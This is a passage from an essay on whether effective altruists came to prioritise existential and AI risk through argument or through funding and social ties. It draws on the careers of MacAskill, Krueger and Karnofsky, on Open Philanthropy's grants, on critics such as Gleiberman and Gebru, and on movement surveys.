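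For engineered pathogens, by contrast, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent comes to about 10,000 expected deaths a year from extinction. A donor who accepted that figure and cared only about people now alive would have little reason to focus on preventing extinction, though they might still pay to prevent the smaller pandemics that everyone in the tournament thought more likely.

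## Whether arguments or money and social ties changed minds

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued about extinction for four months and hardly changed one another's minds. Many effective altruists, though, did change theirs over several years. One explanation is that good arguments gradually persuaded them. Another is that the founders had these worries from the start, which then spread because people who shared them ran the organisations, gave the money and befriended the newcomers.

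### MacAskill's slow conversion

When MacAskill met Ord in 2009, he asked what might be fundamentally wrong with the plan for Giving What We Can. Ord said that perhaps they should be working on existential risks instead. "I thought this was totally crackpot at the time," MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in August 2022. By his account, he stopped thinking so within three to six months, accepted the case for working on these risks over the next several years, and made them the focus of his work in 2017.

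He remembers having ordinary intellectual doubts. He took existential risk to mean extinction, so the case for working on it seemed to depend on whether it is a loss if happy people never exist. He also thought that economic growth and better education might be the best way to help future generations. He later decided that faster growth makes little difference in the very long run, because it only means technology reaches its limits sooner. The work itself had also become more concrete. In 2009 it was mostly speculation on blogs and at the edges of academia, but by 2022 he could point to lamps that might kill viruses in the air and to experiments on whether AI models deceive people.

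This sounds like someone being persuaded, but he gave this account 13 years later, in the month he published a book defending the view. The story of a reluctant convert also suited the book, which he said he wrote to convince the person he had been a decade earlier.

His writing from the time suggests he was fairly sympathetic by 2012. That year, in a passage Gleiberman quotes, he wrote that new effective altruists usually begin with poverty or animals and are often then convinced by the arguments for reducing existential risk. In a discussion of his LessWrong post *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity* that November, he predicted that a dollar given to 80,000 Hours would do significantly more than a dollar's worth of good for existential risk alone. He was asking for donations from people who cared about existential risk, so the prediction doesn't show how he ranked the causes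 himself, but he clearly no longer thought the idea was crackpot.

His 2015 book, *Doing Good Better*, contained much less of this. He said in 2022 that a book fully representing his and his colleagues' views would have been broader, but his publishers had not wanted it to be too weird. He said he would have preferred to treat global health, animal welfare and existential risk equally.

His memories of the *Superintelligence* seminars also need to be treated with care, because he drew a different lesson from the same events after his work had changed. In 2012 and 2013 he attended sessions at the Future of Humanity Institute on the ideas that became Bostrom's book. He would have guessed that it would sell 1,000 or 2,000 copies, but by 2022 it had sold 200,000. In an interview that year, he said he had underestimated the book but had been right to build a movement instead of joining the seminar.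 In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled finding the sessions frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky", and said he had been proved wrong. By then he was doing early theoretical work on AI himself, and he gave the seminars' influence as one of his reasons.

Both friends and arguments influenced his decision in 2017. Friends he respected were telling him there was an even chance of human-level AI within five years. He looked into the claim and wasn't convinced, but the investigation raised other questions that eventually led to his book on the long-term future.

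### A worried student in Montreal

David Krueger, the machine learning researcher who listed his colleagues' reasons for ignoring AI risk, is a useful comparison because he began to worry about AI among people who mostly dismissed the risk. He recalls thinking of AI as pure science fiction until 2007, when a fellow student who admired Kurzweil persuaded him that its arrival would be the most important event in history. He still assumed it was about a century away. In late 2012 he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks, saw how well they now worked, and lowered his estimate to a couple of decades in an afternoon.

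Krueger joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it, and mostly they hadn't. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

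Krueger wrote this account more than a decade later, but he also reproduces an email from the time. After *Superintelligence* came out, Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, sent the group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely", and that the subject was quickly becoming a reputable field. The discussion had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. So Krueger held the view at the time and defended it to someone with power over his career.

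His case shows that someone could reach this conclusion without the movement's money or approval. But he was hardly typical, since he believes he was only the second person to enter AI research largely because of the risk of extinction.

Karnofsky was struck by how favourably *Superintelligence* was received, but Krueger recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by it. Krueger thinks they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Both men may be right about the researchers they knew. If so, Karnofsky's impression of expert opinion depended partly on whom he happened to meet.

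### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff compared possible causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They chose biosecurity and, after more hesitation, AI. In early 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalls worrying that AI might no longer be neglected, because whatever had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors too. Someone simply following rich and fashionable people would have found Musk's gift encouraging.

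Open Philanthropy reviewed the Institute's request for research proposals and decided to help fund it. It also paid Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, to survey the field. During the same year, Karnofsky changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world, and in 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity.

Open Philanthropy's early grants went partly to insiders and partly to outsiders. It gave the Future of Life Institute about $1.2 million in 2015. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell but only $500,000 to MIRI, saying it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. If social ties had decided the grants, MIRI would probably have received more. In biosecurity, one of Open Philanthropy's first large grants was $16 million in early 2017 to a health security centre at Johns Hopkins that was older than the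 effective altruism movement.

Still, a funder can't measure how tractable a problem like AI safety is, so it has to ask people who have thought about it. In 2015, many of those people belonged to the effective altruism movement or knew someone who did.

### Karnofsky's housemates

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind because his social circle had changed. He thought this was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute, and heard some people's views through him. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but were not closely involved. He said he had little social contact with the rest of the movement, though he worked with many of its members.

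Other parts of his essay suggest that the movement influenced him more than this. He began to study the Singularity Institute more closely in 2011, and he thinks this was partly because its supporters were becoming interested in GiveWell and asking him whether to donate to the institute. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and visiting Britain in 2014 and 2015, he met more of the movement's members and was impressed by several of them, especially Carl Shulman. As his opinion of them rose, he became more inclined to think their arguments were carefully reasoned.

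He may have been right to call his friendships a minor factor, because much of this was professional respect. Respect can be a good reason to listen to someone, but it also made him readier to believe conclusions he had not checked himself.

By 2016 he thought of the movement as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. He had also decided to fund the movement's growth, and Beckstead was leading that work. Members who had helped change his mind could now use Open Philanthropy's money to persuade other people.

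The ties soon became closer. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The grant came two years after Karnofsky accepted that the risk was real, so it isn't much evidence about why he changed his mind. But it does show how hard it had become to find a major decision about AI safety funding that didn't involve friends.

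### The case that the concern came first

Gleiberman gives the most detailed evidence that concern about existential risk was present in effective altruism from the beginning. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that he thought Bostrom had told him about existential risk on the day they met, in 2003. Pablo Stafforini, who later became MacAskill's research assistant, founded the Argentine branch of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003. Bostrom had co-founded the association in 1998, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of him. In 2007 Shulman posted a set of priorities on Felicifia that Gleiberman considers virtually identical to those of longtermists today.

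Gleiberman argues that the founders passed this concern on by using the same words in two ways. A newcomer learns that being impartial means caring about people however far away they live, and gives money for malaria nets. Later they hear that it also means caring about people however far in the future they live, and that preventing extinction helps the most people. She calls this a "credibility bridge", because trust earned by work on poverty carries over to a much stranger cause.

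Some people in the movement saw work on poverty as a way to attract supporters. Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, wrote in 2018 that the group prioritized the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". The LessWrong guide *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* advises readers to help communities such as 80,000 Hours grow, because their members tend to be unusually interested in existential risk.

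But people making an honest argument also lead others step by step from a belief they hold to one they don't. Peter Singer did this when he compared a child drowning in a pond with a child dying overseas. Someone who thinks distance in time differs from distance in space can reject the second step, from people overseas to people in the future, and many did. Gleiberman accepts that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good. Her criticism is fairest where leaders thought one cause was most important but told newcomers mainly about another.

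Her chronology also weakens the more familiar explanation that money drew effective altruists to existential risk. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) describes longtermism as an outgrowth of a modestly funded movement that originally focused on poverty and farm animals and later directed more than $400 million a year. But if Ord was discussing existential risk with Bostrom from 2003, money from technology billionaires a decade later can't have caused his interest. *Selling longtermism* (Salon, 2022) fits the dates better, because it describes supporters gaining influence behind the scenes for years before a publicity campaign in 2022.

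In Beckstead's career, ideas, jobs and friendships overlapped. In 2011 he entered part of his thesis in a writing contest run by Bostrom's institute, and won. He helped found the Centre for Effective Altruism, took a job at the institute, then moved to Open Philanthropy, where he worked for his housemate and directed grants to the movement. He had also written one of the most careful defences of the importance of the far future. His friends and employers had good reason to admire his work, but they were also likely to agree with it.

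Ordinary members mixed as well. The callers in *Notes from Online Optimal Philanthropy Meetup*, from October 2012, included Beckstead, a teacher at a rationality organisation, and a student, Peter Hurford, who was giving away a tenth of his small income. Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, is one of the AI forecasters whom Matthews praised in 2026. Calls like this could have influenced him without any trickery, just by keeping him in conversation with people who cared about AI.

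### The critics of AI safety's culture

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace seven movements, among them transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, back to twentieth-century eugenics. They call these movements the TESCREAL bundle, after their initials, and argue that the movements inherited a vision of a perfected, expanding humanity. In their view, this vision drives the race to build general AI. They also argue that both the hope that AI will bring utopia and the fear that it will kill everyone distract people from the harm AI companies already do.

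Concern about existential risk has roots in transhumanism, as Bostrom's early definition of the term makes plain. But people with the same intellectual roots don't necessarily share beliefs. Krueger was introduced to AI by an admirer of Kurzweil and soon came to fear the future Kurzweil hoped for. Many people who worry about AI also want companies to stop building it, so using a single label for them and for those who welcome it hides the disagreement that matters most.

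Also in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors gave a better explanation of how agreement might grow without much new evidence. They studied AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge, and looked at its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Someone might read about the danger on a forum, get career advice from a believer, enter a contest judged by other believers, and then take a job producing research that the next newcomer reads. The group would become more confident even if everyone involved were honest.

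Some of this happens in every academic field. Cancer researchers also train students, award prizes and cite their friends, but they can see whether patients live longer, and a failed treatment embarrasses its supporters. People working on the risk of human extinction from AI have had no such test of their main claim, so they have a greater need for outsiders willing to say they are wrong.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) notes that existential risk studies attracted money from the technology industry. He also argues that work in the field often supports that industry's outlook and ambitions, but he doesn't show that donors gave for that reason. The belief that AI will be immensely powerful does flatter the people who build it, but it is much less convenient for them if people also believe that AI might kill everyone and that governments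 should restrain it.

### What Tallinn and Musk paid for

In Jaan Tallinn's case, the argument came before the money. He looked for someone who could refute the Singularity Institute, found nobody, and became a donor. He then helped to found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, which held the Puerto Rico conference in early 2015. Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers in August 2014, and he donated $10 million soon after the conference.

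An argument persuaded Tallinn, who helped to create an organisation. That organisation's conference helped to persuade Karnofsky, who later directed far larger sums. No one had to be paid to change their mind, but an equally good argument that interested no rich person might never have been discussed at a conference.

Some people immediately suspected Musk's influence. Krueger argued in his email to the Montreal group that anyone who looked at the people involved in the Future of Life Institute would see it was "clearly not just a matter of Elon Musk distorting their research priorities".

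Donors also affected who stayed in the movement. Gleiberman names Tallinn as a major funder, along with Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away. As their grants grew, graduates who accepted the case for AI safety could make a career of it, while those who rejected it usually had to find work elsewhere. Over time this would make the movement's professionals more worried about AI than the people who had first heard the argument, even if nobody changed their mind for money.

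### Did opinion move before the money?

Support for the cause was common before the large grants began. In July 2014, GiveWell wrote that "a popular idea" among effective altruists was that most of the people they could help had not been born yet. In the movement's first survey that year, just over half of the members who answered supported work on the far future, AI or existential risk. Musk and Open Philanthropy made their first large gifts to AI safety in 2015, so those gifts can't have created this support.

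Smaller sums had come much earlier, though. James Martin's gift to Oxford had paid Bostrom's first researchers since 2005, and donations from Thiel and others had kept the Singularity Institute running. Without this money, fewer people would have had time to write the essays that members were reading.

Opinion moved further after 2015. In the 2019 survey, about two-fifths of respondents chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Respondents could choose several causes in 2014, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The reason for the shift is also unclear from its timing, because AI was improving while the grants were growing. MacAskill remembers discussion of how soon powerful AI might arrive becoming especially energetic in 2017, the year after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

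Support for existential risk work can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a movement has 100 members, of whom 60 favour work on poverty and 40 favour work on existential risk. If 20 of the poverty supporters leave, support for existential risk work rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Something like this may have happened in effective altruism. Gleiberman writes that many people who at first resisted the new emphasis on AI seem to have drifted away since 2018, while still believing in effective giving.

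Departures were only part of the explanation. About two-fifths of respondents in 2019 said they had changed their preferred cause since joining, and just over half of these, nearly a quarter of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future. Respondents were recalling their past views, which people often misremember, and the survey could not reach those who had stopped reading the movement's websites. The surveys also left out the people poverty charities serve, who had the most to lose if donors moved to another cause.

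### How much the group's agreement is worth

A belief can be true whatever caused someone to hold it. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because somebody they trusted told them, and they are right. Doubts about AI risk also had social causes, so if social influence discredited a belief, it would discredit both sides. Krueger's labmates thought he was crazy before they had considered the question, and AI researchers' careers would have been less comfortable if their work was dangerous.

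How much an outsider should learn from many people agreeing depends on how many of them studied the claim for themselves. Suppose an outsider meets ten people who believe a claim that started with a 1 per cent chance of being true. Suppose also that a careful person who studies the claim is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If all ten studied it separately, the odds in its favour double ten times, and its probability rises to about 91 per cent. If one studied it and the other nine trusted that person, the odds double only once, and the probability rises to about 2 per cent.

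Effective altruists were somewhere between these extremes. Ord, Beckstead and Shulman all thought hard about existential risk, but they read the same essays and talked to one another. When another person at Oxford became convinced, it was therefore weaker evidence than when someone like Russell did, since he had a long career in AI and didn't need the movement's approval.

Agreement is even harder to interpret because people who reject an argument may leave. If 1,000 people hear an argument and only the 200 who accept it stay, everyone who remains will agree, just as they would if only 50 had accepted it. An outsider can't learn anything from their agreement without knowing how many people heard the argument and left, and nobody kept that count.

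The influence of money and social ties matters much more for claims about engineered pathogens than for arguments people can check for themselves. A reader can find the weak points in Beckstead's case for the far future without knowing who employed him. But some of the movement's members said their best reasons for worrying about engineered pathogens were too dangerous to publish. Outsiders could then judge the claim only by judging the people who made it, and most of those people knew each other.
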